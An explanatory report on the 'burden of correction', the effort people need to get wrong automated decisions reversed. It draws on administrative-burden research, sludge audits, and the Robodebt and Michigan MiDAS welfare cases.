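# The Burden of Correction: Measuring What It Takes to Reverse an AI System's Error

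## What is the burden of correction, and why do accuracy scores miss it?

The burden of correction is the time, persistence and documentation a person needs to get an AI system's wrong decision or output reversed. Developers and buyers usually judge such systems by how often they are wrong, which does not measure how hard their mistakes are to undo.

A woman applies for a childcare subsidy. Software compares her application with a wage database, finds an income above the limit and refuses her. No official looks at the file. Nine days later she gets a letter whose only explanation is "income too high". She phones the agency three times before a clerk tells her, on day 20, that the total includes wages from a warehouse in a town where she has never worked. Someone with the same name earned them. To prove it, she collects twelve monthly bank statements and a letter from the warehouse, and on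 day 34 she appeals. Eight weeks later an official opens the same database, sees the same wages and upholds the refusal. She then appeals to an outside panel with a statement from the tax office, and wins on day 160. But nobody corrects the database, so the software refuses her again at the next monthly run, and she has to write once more before the money arrives on day 195.

The time to correction runs from the wrong decision until its effects are gone, so here it is 195 days rather than 160. This count leaves out the hours she spent on the phone and at the copier. Persistence is the number of separate attempts it took: three calls, two appeals and a letter after she had already won. Documentation is the proof she had to find and hand over, some of it from organisations that had no duty to help her. *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025) summarises research on people's dealings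 with public agencies, which divides similar burdens into learning, compliance and psychological costs. If she had stopped at any point, the refusal would have become an uncorrected error, which is a wrong decision that stays in force because nobody appealed, the appeal failed, or nobody acted on a successful appeal.

Real challenges fail at much the same stages. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) cites reports of US states that gave people no notice of an algorithmic decision, explained it badly or didn't tell them how to appeal. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) lists five points of failure. The person may get no reason for the decision, or a reason she has nothing to check against. She may have evidence but nowhere to take it, or a forum with no clear criteria for winning. Even if she wins, nothing may change, as when a bureau admits an error but never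 updates the record.

Stewart also coded 168 legal and regulatory disputes over algorithmic decisions. Among those that had ended, challengers with at least partial access to evidence about the system got a favourable result in 101 of 109 cases, compared with 1 of 11 for those with no access. This gap does not establish that access caused the better results, because Stewart coded the cases alone and warns of substantial selection effects. People who reach a court or a regulator have also already got past the stages at which others give up.

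### What the scores count

Accuracy is the share of a system's decisions that are correct, usually measured on a set of test cases with known answers. Suppose 1,000 people apply for the subsidy and 800 qualify. The software wrongly refuses 40 of the 800 and wrongly approves 20 of the other 200. It is right 940 times, so its accuracy is 94%.

Each kind of mistake also has its own rate. If refusal is the "positive" result, in the medical-test sense, then the false positive rate is the share of qualifying applicants whom the software refuses, which is 40 in 800, or 5%. The false negative rate is the share of non-qualifying applicants whom it approves, which is 20 in 200, or 10%. An agency that treats approval as the positive result would swap the two names, so readers need to know which definition it uses. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*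 (2025) also defines precision, which is the proportion of items given a label that should have it. Of the 220 refusals here, 180 (82%) were right, and nearly one in five refused applicants should have received the money.

All of these figures are fixed once the software decides. Suppose two agencies run software with exactly these results, so that their accuracy and both error rates are the same and each has wrongly refused 40 families. One agency shows applicants the wage records behind a refusal, lets them dispute an entry online and has an official check it within the week. The other handles refusals as in the invented case. At the first agency, most of the 40 could have their money in a few days, while at the second some will wait half a year and some will never get it.

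More detailed accuracy scores would still not measure the burden of correction. Burnell et al. (2023) criticised aggregate metrics for hiding where a system fails, giving the example of a face classifier whose 90% accuracy looked impressive until someone broke the results down. From a breakdown, the agencies would learn which families are wrongly refused, but not what those families then have to do about it. Time gets particularly little attention. Susser (2022) made that complaint in *Decision Time* about the debate on automated decisions in general, though the concern there was how quickly decisions are made, not how quickly they are reversed.

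European law leaves room for a broader view of accuracy. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to specify and justify their accuracy metrics, but according to *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026), neither the Act nor current technical standards prescribe which metrics to use. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) interprets "accuracy" in the Act more broadly as performance, meaning a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose. A subsidy system whose wrong refusals last six months arguably serves its purpose less well than one whose wrong refusals last a week.

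Saxena, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *AI Mismatches*, define performance as a model's ability to perform a task that fulfils a human need. They note that a mediocre transcript is good enough for voicemail, where people can generally understand the message despite the errors, but inadequate for a court case. Voicemail readers correct the errors in their heads with almost no effort.

### Users and decision subjects

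The voicemail reader is a user. She can see the output and fix it herself, just as a programmer can rewrite a faulty function. A decision subject, the person a system makes a decision about, cannot edit the result and has to persuade an institution to change it.

For users, much of the burden is noticing the error at all. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which deals with AI in regulated firms, argues that the burden of checking may limit deployment more than the frequency of error does. It notes that every pilot reports accuracy, but almost none report whether the tool's errors are detectable or whether staff can trace its citations. *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark for agents (AI systems that act on a user's behalf), comes closer to measuring correction itself. It scores whether an agent that has made an error repairs it, stays within its authorization while doing so, and tells the user.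 But these scores cover only the agent's behavior, and a decision subject's difficulty is mostly with people and procedures.

The decision subject also starts at a disadvantage. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, point out that developers and deploying institutions have to show that a model is reliable overall, while she has to detect the error in her own case. She is a layperson, and the institution may prefer that she fail, since it can lose trust or face liability if the error comes to light.

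Sometimes a user has to persuade an institution, not just the software, to correct an AI system's error. A customer paid full fares to fly with Air Canada after its website chatbot told him, contrary to the airline's policy, that he could apply for a bereavement fare once he had travelled. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) recounts that a representative admitted the chatbot's information was misleading, and that the airline said it would update the chatbot but did not grant the refund. He got about C$812 only after a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay.

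Most evidence on correction concerns decision subjects, because formal appeals leave records. Evaluations of AI systems mostly concern users and the outputs they ask for, so the two bodies of work seldom describe the same people.

### Contestation and recourse

A refused applicant can try to have the decision reversed by challenging it as wrong, which is called contestation, or change their own circumstances so that the system decides differently next time, which is called recourse. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) distinguish the two by whether the decision is presumed to be valid, as in recourse, or possibly incorrect, as in contestation. They argue that research on explainable AI has concentrated on recourse.

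In lending, recourse advice might be to pay off an outstanding loan, while contestation might mean proving that the loan is somebody else's. The woman in the invented case could get recourse advice that accurately reflected the software's rule ("earn less") but was of no use to her, since she never had the income. A borrower whom the bank refused by mistake may also follow the advice, reapply and get the loan. The bank then sees a satisfied customer and never records its mistake, so a count of errors would miss it.

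A bank that lends only to applicants whose probability of repayment is above a chosen threshold will turn away some people who would have repaid. Freiesleben and colleagues call such a refusal normatively incorrect, because the bank wants to lend to people who repay, but it can still be epistemically correct, meaning that it follows from the applicant's true data, the true probability and the bank's threshold. Anyone who measures the burden of correction has to decide whether to count such refusals as errors, which is easier to decide when a refusal results from a false record or a bad estimate.

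Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should lead a decision maker, by its own standards, to reverse a decision. The first is false data, such as the warehouse wages. The second is relevant evidence that the system did not use, such as the drafts or version history that a student accused of cheating might produce. The third is disagreement among equally good models. Developers make partly arbitrary choices in training, and models that perform equally well overall can produce different decisions about the same person. If ten such models split seven to three over an applicant, at least three are wrong about her, whichever answer is right.

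How hard it is to document an error depends heavily on who holds the proof. The student has her drafts at home, but an applicant cannot train nine alternative versions of the bank's model, and the woman could not open the wage database.

The burden of correction also depends on how much proof the institution demands, and when. Huang and Grote distinguish two standards. Information meets the triggering standard if it shows a serious enough possibility of error to start a review, and the overturn standard if it is sufficient to reverse the decision. They base their definition of contestability on the triggering standard, which is less demanding.

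In the invented case, wages from a town where the woman had never worked should have been enough to start a review on day 20. An official with access to tax records could probably have settled the matter quickly. Instead, the agency left her to investigate and gather enough proof to overturn the decision. An institution removes much of the burden when it takes over the investigation once someone has raised a serious doubt.

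For simplicity, Huang and Grote assume that the decision is fully automated. When an official makes the decision using a model's recommendation, the decision subject also needs to know how the official used it, because the official may have compensated for a bad recommendation or misused a good one.

### The proposal and where it comes from

This report examines a proposal that organisations that use AI systems to make or shape decisions should measure the burden of correction and report it with the error rate as part of the system's performance. The best reason to do this is that the harm of a wrong decision depends on how long the decision lasts and whether it ever ends, and an error rate measures neither. When appeals are so tiring that people give up, an agency can even save money, and its accuracy score doesn't change.

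Nobody appears to have proposed this measure by name, and the idea draws on several literatures. The phrase goes back at least to a work on public administration, Widlak and Peeters (2020), *Administrative errors and the burden of correction and consequence*. They treat errors as an overlooked cause of administrative burden. Citizens have to get the error corrected and also deal with its consequences, such as the loss of a benefit, and the problem gets worse when agencies share data. Holler, Tarshish and Kaplan (2024), in *That's where the hunt for the correction begins*, examine people's experiences of such errors. Neither work offers a metric for AI.

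The nearest thing to a measure of this burden is the Contestability Assessment Score from *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues, 2025), a self-assessment that combines eight properties into a score from 0 to 1. One of these properties, ease of contestation, has a weight of 0.07, against 0.30 for explainability. It consists of ten yes-or-no items, such as free filing, support in several languages and clear timelines, which record the features an organisation offers. An agency would earn the point for a clear timeline whether it promised an answer in two weeks or two years.

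Others have proposed parts of this idea. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) sets a practical test of whether a person affected by a decision can see how to challenge it, get a prompt and impartial reconsideration, and receive an explanation and a remedy. It also calls for public reporting on how challenges change outcomes. A trade article, *Every AI Rollout Needs an Employee Correction Window*, urges employers to add "correction metrics" when they introduce AI at work.

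The most serious objection is that the burden comes from the institution rather than the AI. Interviewees in *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023), a study of municipal AI, described appeal procedures that can be costly for citizens and still rely heavily on paper mail. They also said that some services, including parking monitoring, let citizens see the data on their case and file an appeal online. Moving paper appeals online would lower the burden without any change to the model. In the Netherlands, a national office helps people correct errors in government records, including errors that involve several agencies, and tries to stop the resulting fines and reminders where possible, according to West Maas en Waal's municipal web page *Reporting center for errors in government registrations*. This help is equally useful whether the error came from a clerk's typing or an algorithm.

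The software still contributes to the burden. If it had stored and printed which wages counted against the woman, she could have learned this on the day the letter came. Software also affects how many errors there are to correct. Digital Government Hub's *Complexity, errors, and administrative burdens* summarises a study of US unemployment insurance in which automation improved accuracy in simpler programmes but could increase errors in more complex ones. A figure for the burden of correction would therefore describe one system as used by one institution, and the same model could have a good figure at one agency and a terrible one at another.

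## How do researchers measure the burden of dealing with an institution?

Scholars of public administration have studied the institution's part in this burden for more than a decade and measure it in several ways. Most of their research concerns people applying for benefits rather than appealing decisions, and very little of it isolates software's role in a decision.

### Three kinds of cost

*Administrative Burden* (Moynihan, Herd and Harvey, 2014) introduced the division of burden into learning, compliance and psychological costs. Learning costs come from searching for information about a service and working out how it applies to you. After a refusal, this means finding out why the agency refused, whether you can appeal, and if so, to whom and by when.

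Compliance costs come from following the rules, mostly by filling in forms and supplying documents. For example, someone who appeals online after being denied US disability benefits has to complete a separate report on their condition and treatment before the agency will process the appeal.

Psychological costs include stigma, stress and the loss of control over one's own affairs. A food assistance applicant interviewed for *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* said a caseworker had seen their documents and still recorded an income of tens of thousands of dollars. To appeal, an applicant has to argue with an office that has already disbelieved them.

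Learning, compliance and psychological costs overlap, since a shorter form also causes less stress. Moynihan and colleagues found the strongest evidence for the effects of compliance costs and weaker evidence for psychological ones. In one experiment they cite, researchers tried to reduce the stigma of a US tax credit for low earners, for instance by presenting it as a reward for hard work, but this didn't increase the number of people who claimed it. However, rewording a letter about a tax credit is very different from reducing the strain of an actual dispute.

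Researchers also use behavioural economics to explain why burdens that look minor to an administrator can deter so many people. People tend to overvalue their existing situation and to give the present more weight than the future. Both tendencies discourage people from appealing, because the refusal is already in force and the work comes months before any money.

Administrative burden is broader than red tape, which scholars usually define as rules that serve no legitimate purpose. A request for proof of income is a burden even when the agency has a good reason to ask. Measuring burden therefore can't show on its own that an institution asks too much.

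### Burdens by choice

Moynihan and colleagues argue that governments often choose how much burden to impose, and that they can do so quietly because few people debate the length of a form. They used 24 interviews, application forms, handbooks and internal memos to study Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans with low incomes or disabilities, under three governors of Wisconsin. Under Tommy Thompson and Jim Doyle, who wanted more people insured, the state shortened forms and let people apply by post, by phone and later online. Thompson's officials told staff to look for missing proof themselves rather than turn an applicant away. Under Scott Walker, who doubted this approach, the state added a renewal fee and lengthened the wait to return after a missed premium from six months to a year.

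The researchers inferred that the changes were deliberate because they matched what each governor wanted. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from a single state, which the researchers picked to illustrate their argument.

In *Administrative Burden*, Herd and Moynihan (2018) describe a company that profits from the burden. The US tax authority already has enough data to calculate the bill in advance for an estimated 40% of taxpayers, who would then only need to check and approve it. Intuit, which sells tax software, fought this idea and spent $13 million on federal lobbying.

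They also argue that burdens fall hardest on the people least able to cope with them. Nearly everyone eligible for Social Security pensions or Medicare gets them, but only about 65% of those eligible for food assistance receive it. Programmes for poor people have to separate the eligible from the ineligible, so they ask for more proof. Burden explains only part of the gap, because some people don't want the benefit. In one survey of people who were probably eligible for food assistance but weren't receiving it, 27% said they would not apply, many because they disliked the idea of living on government handouts. *Administrative Burden as a Mechanism of Inequality in Policy Implementation* (Herd, Hoynes and colleagues, 2023) describes burdens as both a source and a consequence of inequality.

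If the same pattern holds for appeals, the average time to correction could look tolerable because it leaves out the people who found it hardest to appeal and so never did.

### Official burden hours

The US government counts burden in hours. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a federal agency that wants information from the public must estimate how long people will take to provide it and get clearance from the White House's budget office. *Controlling Paperwork Burdens on the Public*, part of the Code of Federal Regulations, defines burden as the total time, effort or money that people spend to produce, keep or provide the information, including the time they spend reading instructions.

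The White House's *FY 2023 Paperwork Burden Accounting* (2024) put the total federal paperwork burden at 10.503 billion hours, up from 10.343 billion a year earlier. By March 2026 it had reached 11.6 billion hours across more than 10,000 forms and documents, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Americans to Spend 11.6 Billion Hours Completing Federal Compliance Forms* (2026). Agencies treat these hours as a measure of performance, and ResponsiveGov, in *Reducing Administrative Burdens* (2025), praises the Department of Homeland Security for cutting 21 million of them. But the total can change even when no one's experience changes. In 2023, "adjustments", which include revised estimates and changes in how many people file, added 171 million hours, while agencies' own discretionary decisions added 16 million.

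Some of the estimates cover appeals. A person whose claim the Social Security Administration has denied can ask for reconsideration, in which an official who took no part in the first decision reviews the whole claim. The agency's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2024) estimates that this request takes 8 minutes on paper or in an interview and 15 minutes online. For 786,356 people a year, the estimated total is 157,014 hours, an average of 12 minutes each. A request for a hearing before a judge takes an estimated 10 or 15 minutes.

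In 2019 a Social Security Administration notice estimated that the online forms for an appeal took five minutes. NOSSCR (2019), an organisation of lawyers and others who represent claimants, called this "a severe underestimate". The agency replied in its *Supporting Statement for Form SSA-561-U2* that the estimate covered the appeal form only. An online disability appeal also requires a report on the claimant's condition, and the two together take about 60 minutes. The agency counts the time for that report separately, under the report's own number. An estimate of 15 minutes may be fair for the appeal form alone, but it is a quarter of the time the agency expects a disability claimant to spend online.

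Even the full hour leaves out the phone calls, the wait for a ruling and any second attempt. In the invented childcare case, this method would count only two appeal forms, perhaps half an hour of work, in a dispute that lasted 195 days. It also leaves out people who wanted to appeal but gave up.

The Social Security Administration also converts the time into money, and the result depends heavily on the hourly rate it uses. In its 2024 notice, the agency valued an appellant's hour at $31.48, the average US wage. In the earlier supporting statement, it had used $11.70. The 2024 notice also covers a study of people who were recently homeless, for which the agency valued a participant's hour at $13.30, based on average disability payments. The estimated dollar burden can therefore nearly triple while the work stays the same, and a burden on poor people can look small because their time is valued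 at a lower rate.

The Social Security Administration also has a form for requesting corrections to earnings records, and it estimates how long people need to make the request. The woman in the childcare case needed a similar correction from the wage database. Such an estimate could be a useful part of a burden figure, but it covers only the time it takes to ask for a correction, not the time it takes to get one.

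### Waiting times and surveys

The Social Security Administration already logs some of the missing time. It reports that visitors to its field offices waited an average of 24 minutes in fiscal year 2024. At that average, someone who goes there to file an 8-minute request for reconsideration spends three-quarters of the 32 minutes waiting. The agency includes this wait in the dollar cost of an appeal but not in the burden hours. For another item in the notice, it uses a 21-minute average of office and phone waits, which implies a phone wait of about 18 minutes.

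Logs don't depend on memory, and they can cover every visitor, not just a sample. But they usually record individual visits and calls rather than problems. A person who phones six times about the same mistake and waits 20 minutes each time appears as six moderate waits instead of two hours spent on one problem. Averages also hide the worst cases. In *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens*, food-assistance applicants described phone queues of several hours and email replies that took days or weeks. Their accounts don't contradict the Social Security average, because they were dealing with a different programme and the researchers had recruited only people with at least one rejection.

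Surveys can measure parts of the burden that logs don't record, such as confusion and stress. A short survey scale might ask one question each about how hard it was to find information, how hard the paperwork was, and how frustrated the person felt. For *Experiences of Administrative Burden in Context*, Baekgaard, Martin and Petersen (2025) surveyed 10,106 people in Denmark, Mexico, South Korea, the UK and the US in late 2022. They asked how long people had recently spent on administrative tasks related to health care, benefits, taxes and care work, and how they had felt while doing them.

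People in the US and Mexico reported spending considerably more time on dealings with the state than people in the other three countries. Burdens were most notable in welfare benefits, and were often heaviest for vulnerable groups. Yet in all five countries, people associated these dealings with more positive than negative feelings, especially in health and care, which surprised the researchers. We probably can't infer much about appeals from this, because people who appeal have already been let down, whereas someone arranging care for a parent may be glad to get it done.

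The survey relied on people's memories and on online panels, which are a poor way to find people who struggle with computers. More seriously, measuring burden by reported time makes it look lighter for people who give up. Someone who looks at an appeal form for ten minutes and gives up will report ten minutes, while someone who persists and wins may report thirty hours.

### Sludge audits

Sludge is a newer name for excessive or unjustified friction. Sunstein's *Sludge Audits* calls on companies and public institutions to audit themselves for it regularly, partly because friction can do far more harm than they expect. An auditor follows a process step by step, notes where people get stuck and estimates the burden each obstacle puts on them. According to the OECD's *Fixing frictions*, 16 governments from 14 countries carried out such audits in a joint programme with the Australian state of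 New South Wales, which developed the method.

New South Wales has since applied the idea to complaints, which resemble appeals much more closely than benefit applications do. The NSW Behavioural Insights Unit's *Reducing sludge in complaint-handling* (2026) follows a complaint through five stages, from finding the form to what the agency learns afterwards. It reports that the state's registry of births, deaths and marriages was passing complaints through several teams and platforms unnecessarily, which duplicated work and produced contradictory information. At Revenue NSW, which collects the state's taxes and fines, an audit found that customers believed staff were still handling complaints that staff had already marked as resolved. Appeal statistics based on an agency's closing dates could likewise count cases as finished while the people who appealed are still waiting.

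TAFE NSW, a public training provider, used automation as a remedy. It added a list of topics to its online complaint form so the system could send 25% of complaints straight to the right team.

The state's Early Learning Commission found that clear, thorough letters about the outcome of a complaint, which also acknowledged bad experiences, led to fewer requests for internal review. People may have understood the decision and accepted it, but persuasive letters could also have discouraged people from challenging wrong decisions. The NSW Behavioural Insights Unit lists both increases and decreases in complaints among the effects of sludge, so the number of complaints alone can't measure friction.

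Audits are quick and point to the step that needs fixing. They are less suited to comparing institutions, because two auditors may disagree about which frictions are unnecessary. Atzori (2025), in *Measuring Administrative Friction*, argues that existing definitions of sludge and models for auditing it are vague and hard to apply, and proposes a framework based on transaction costs. *What is sludge?* raises a related problem with Sunstein's definition. If sludge is usually bad for people but sometimes good, an institution can't simply aim to remove all of it.

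### Does friction screen out weak claims?

Economists have argued that some friction might be good. Suppose an agency cannot tell who really needs a benefit, and makes everyone queue for an hour. People with little need may decide the benefit isn't worth the wait, while people in serious need stay. Everyone in the queue wastes an hour, but more of the money goes to those who need it most. Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982) made this case in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, and economists now call such a requirement an ordeal. An agency could similarly defend a tedious appeals process by arguing that it deters people with hopeless cases.

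The argument depends on the people most in need being willing and able to put up with the ordeal. It fails if they are too ill to queue or can't take time off work. Even where friction keeps out some bad claims, Herd and Moynihan ask how many good ones it may also keep out. They think excluding one eligible person for each case of fraud prevented might be justifiable, but excluding ten or a hundred would be much less so.

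In *Who Is Screened Out?*, Deshpande and Li (2019) studied what happened when the Social Security Administration closed field offices, which help people apply for disability benefits. After a closure, the number of disability recipients in the surrounding area fell by 16%, while applications fell by only 10%. The effects were largest for applicants with moderately severe conditions and little education, and crowding at neighbouring offices appeared to matter more than the longer journey.

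Suppose an area produced 100 applications and 50 awards a year before the closure. A 10% fall in applications and a 16% fall in awards would leave 90 applications and 42 awards. If the whole effect came from people who stopped applying, eight of those ten people would have qualified, compared with half of all applicants before. Some of the lost awards may instead have belonged to people who still applied but, without help, made a worse case. Either way, the closures did more harm to people the agency would have approved than to people it would have refused, which is the opposite of what an ordeal is supposed to do.

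The same offices take appeals in person, so closures may well have reduced appeals too. But Deshpande and Li's figures don't show this, because people who have applied and been refused may be more determined or more worn out than first-time applicants.

Field experiments can test the effect of a single step more directly, by removing it for some people and not for others. Moynihan and colleagues cite earlier research in which help with the forms raised applications for food assistance by almost 80%, compared with only telling people they were eligible. In *Take-Up and Targeting*, Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2019) ran a larger trial with 30,000 elderly people in Pennsylvania who were probably eligible for food assistance but not enrolled. They told one group that it was likely to qualify, gave a second group the same information and an offer of help with applying, and gave a third neither.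 Over the next nine months, 6% of the group that got neither enrolled, compared with 11% of those who got only the information and 18% of those who also got the offer of help.

But the people who enrolled because of the information or the help had higher incomes and were less sick than the average person who enrolled without either. The usual obstacles had kept out people in less need, as Nichols and Zeckhauser would have predicted. The two tests gave different results partly because Deshpande and Li looked at whether applicants met the programme's standards, while Finkelstein and Notowidigdo looked at how needy people were within a group that probably already qualified.

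This difference matters for appeals because they are meant to find wrong decisions, and a database error can affect a family with some savings as easily as a destitute one. A process that selects the neediest appellants doesn't necessarily select those the agency wrongly refused. An ordeal could do that only if people knew how strong their cases were, and someone told only "income too high" in a letter has no way of knowing. The screening argument is more convincing where the agency has explained its decision and shown the person the evidence, since she can then judge whether an appeal is worth the trouble.

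### An AI assistant for applicants

Software might supply explanations where they are scarce. For *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens*, researchers interviewed ten people who had been rejected for food assistance in the US at least once. They gave each person a simulated rejection letter and an assistant built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since superseded. They had instructed the assistant to rely on an official policy manual, and participants could ask it about the letter or their own experience.

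Participants hoped mainly for lower learning costs. Real rejection letters had been so vague that some people reapplied without knowing what had gone wrong the first time. Participants thought an assistant could explain which income had counted and why, and help them appeal or reapply. They also expected to spend less time on hold. Some said they would feel freer to ask questions because a machine would not judge them or lose patience.

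The researchers found that these savings depended on trust in the assistant's competence, integrity and benevolence (whether it has the user's interests at heart). People who doubted its competence planned to check its answers on a website or by phoning the office, which would add back some of the work it was supposed to save. People who doubted its integrity had more to find out, such as who would get their data. One participant would not have given the assistant a case number without first calling to ask if it was safe, though she regularly emailed such details to caseworkers. People who doubted its benevolence feared that it would apply the rules more strictly than a person would, and that they would lose a caseworker who might take their side. One man's caseworker, for example, had suggested another document he could use when he had no lease to prove his housing costs.

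Five of the ten people accepted the assistant's answers without checking them. Their trust lowered the burden immediately, but a wrong answer about a deadline or a document could make them lose the appeal. A survey taken the same day would record this as an improvement. Evaluators should therefore follow people until their cases end, and count the errors the assistant causes as well as the phone calls it saves.

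This exploratory study had only ten participants, nine of them with a bachelor's or professional degree, and none used the assistant for a real application or appeal. It suggests how trust could change each kind of burden, but determining the size or even the direction of the effect would require a trial with real cases.

### From applying to appealing

Waiting logs are probably the easiest method to apply to correcting errors, since an appeal leaves dated records at nearly every step. The institution would have to link all the calls, letters and rulings about one error to measure the full time to correction rather than just the length of each appeal.

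Burden-hour estimates would need to cover the whole task, including every form and the search for evidence, and use times from people who have done it. The survey questions need little change, but an agency should draw its sample from everyone it refused, because a survey of appellants alone misses people who gave up.

Sludge audits already extend to complaints, and the NSW Behavioural Insights Unit recommends having outsiders lodge a test complaint to see where they get stuck. An auditor of an AI system could go further by planting a known mistake in a test file, such as another person's wages, then trying to get it removed from every database that copied it. Unlike in most real appeals, the auditor would know from the start that the decision was wrong.

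Field experiments may be the most useful method, because they can reach people who would otherwise have done nothing. An agency could pick refused applicants at random, offer them the kind of help Finkelstein and Notowidigdo offered, and count how many more of them appeal and how many of those extra appeals succeed. If the extra appeals succeeded about as often as the rest, the difficulty of appealing would not be screening out weak cases. If they mostly failed, the agency would still have to check that its reviewers had looked at the new evidence rather than rereading the same wrong database entry.

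## What did it take to reverse wrong automated decisions about welfare benefits?

Welfare agencies in Australia, Michigan, the Netherlands and the UK have all had to concede that their partly or fully automated systems wronged large numbers of people. These cases are unusually good evidence on the burden of correction, because after an ordinary refusal nobody can be sure that the decision was wrong. Most of the software was simple: the Australian and Michigan systems applied fixed rules, and the British one matched two sets of records. Only the Dutch system used machine learning, in which software derives rules from past cases, and it used this to pick files for officials to check.

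### Australia's Robodebt

Centrelink, the Australian welfare agency, pays benefits according to what a person earns each fortnight. Under the scheme known as Robodebt, it compared the earnings people had declared with the annual income their employers had reported to the tax office. If the figures differed and the person didn't explain the difference, the software spread the annual income evenly over the year and calculated a debt from the result.

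Suppose, to simplify the real rates, that a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar of earnings above A$100. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, or A$26,000 in total. She then loses her job and earns nothing for the other 13 fortnights. She is entitled to the full A$500 in each, which she claims, so she owes Centrelink nothing. But the software spreads her A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights, which gives A$1,000 a fortnight, and at that income the benefit would be only A$50. It therefore calculates that she was overpaid A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights and bills her for A$5,850.

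The same formula would give the right result for someone who actually earned A$1,000 every fortnight, but it fails for people with irregular work, who are also the most likely to go on and off benefits. Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission into the scheme, called averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable" in a preface reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

The scheme also moved the burden of proof from Centrelink to the recipient, as LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* explains. The woman in the example could clear herself if she found her 13 payslips, which would add up to A$26,000 and leave no income for her months on benefits. Centrelink looked for overpayments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), so a letter in 2016 could concern a job the recipient had left five years earlier. Early letters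 gave people about three weeks to respond. Centrelink could have asked the employers for the payslips, as its staff often did before Robodebt.

Providing payslips didn't always help. Barnold Law (2022) quotes a youth care shift worker who told a Senate inquiry that they never knew in advance how much they would earn in the next fortnight. Centrelink told the worker to guess, then later demanded a large sum. The worker handed in some payslips, but "that didn't change a thing". Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* recounts that other people couldn't answer Centrelink's letters at all because of disability, distress or disadvantage. Some should have had an exemption or extra help, but the markers on their files often lapsed. Centrelink also passed some debts to private collectors.

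People who took their case to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, had good odds. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* gives the Royal Commission's count of the rulings. In 431 cases (79%), the tribunal was not satisfied that a debt based on averaging was accurate, while in the other 114 it accepted averaging in the circumstances. But the Federal Court later put the number of people with unlawful debts at about 433,000, so only about one in 800 got such a ruling. Others will have won or given up earlier, when they asked Centrelink itself for a review.

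The tribunal first ruled against averaging in 2016, but the scheme ran until 2019. Each ruling settled one person's debt and did not bind Centrelink in later cases. The government chose not to appeal the rulings it lost, although an appeal might have set a precedent. As a result, hundreds of people each had to prove the same flaw in the formula.

Everyone else had their debts corrected through the courts. According to *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the government stopped using averaging as the sole basis for debts in November 2019, and in 2020 it settled a class action and cut all debts that relied on averaging to zero. People with the oldest debts had waited about four years. Many of them had never appealed, and their debts would probably have remained uncorrected if the government had reversed only the decisions that people challenged.

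The government had to refund about A$751 million it had collected in unlawful debts. The 2020 settlement added A$112 million, including legal costs, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. These payments total more than A$1.3 billion, not counting the debts it cancelled before anyone paid them.

### Fraud findings in Michigan

In Michigan, people accused of unemployment fraud by an automated system had to clear themselves. The state's unemployment agency spent $47 million on the system, MiDAS, which looked for mismatches between what claimants and employers had reported. From October 2013, the agency used MiDAS to decide fraud cases without human review. MiDAS applied fixed rules, including one that resembled Robodebt's. A federal appeals court described in 2019 how the software could spread someone's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks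 of the quarter, including weeks when that person had no work.

When MiDAS found a mismatch, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, which asked among other things whether she had deliberately given false information. If she didn't answer within ten days, the software recorded fraud by default, which could bring a penalty of four times the disputed amount. She then had 30 days to appeal.

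Many people never saw the questionnaire, because the agency put it in online accounts they had stopped using after finding work. MiDAS also searched six years of claims, some from as early as 2007, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) cites the state auditor's finding that in 2014 the agency failed to properly notify the people it accused, which kept them from appealing in time.

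When people did appeal, the fraud finding was upheld only 8% of the time, from which Open Minds derives an "error rate" of 92%. Appeals alone can't establish an error rate, because people who appeal may have stronger cases than those who don't. But the state also reviewed its own decisions. According to InsuranceNewsNet, it acknowledged that MiDAS had been wrong in 93% of cases without human review, and confirmed that more than 20,000 of about 50,000 fraud findings were false.

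When the agency finished the review in August 2017, the error rate for decisions made by the software alone had come down to 85% of about 40,000. Staff had been involved in some way in about 22,600 other decisions, and 44% of those were also wrong. Human involvement probably prevented some errors, but it may not explain the whole difference, because staff may have handled different kinds of cases. The 44% error rate still suggests that involving staff was not a sufficient safeguard.

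The agency collected money without waiting for these answers. The State of Michigan's *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations of Unemployment Fraud* (2022) describes how the agency wrongly seized wages, tax refunds and other assets without due process. Bridge Michigan reports that one woman declared bankruptcy and that an electrician was told shortly before Christmas that he owed $13,000.

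Refunds are a poor measure of this harm. Partway through the review, the agency owed a refund in only 13% of the cases it had reversed and had paid out $722,093, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). In many of the other cases, it hadn't collected any of the penalty, but the person had still lived with a fraud finding and a demand for money. Total refunds later rose to $20.8 million, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud*.

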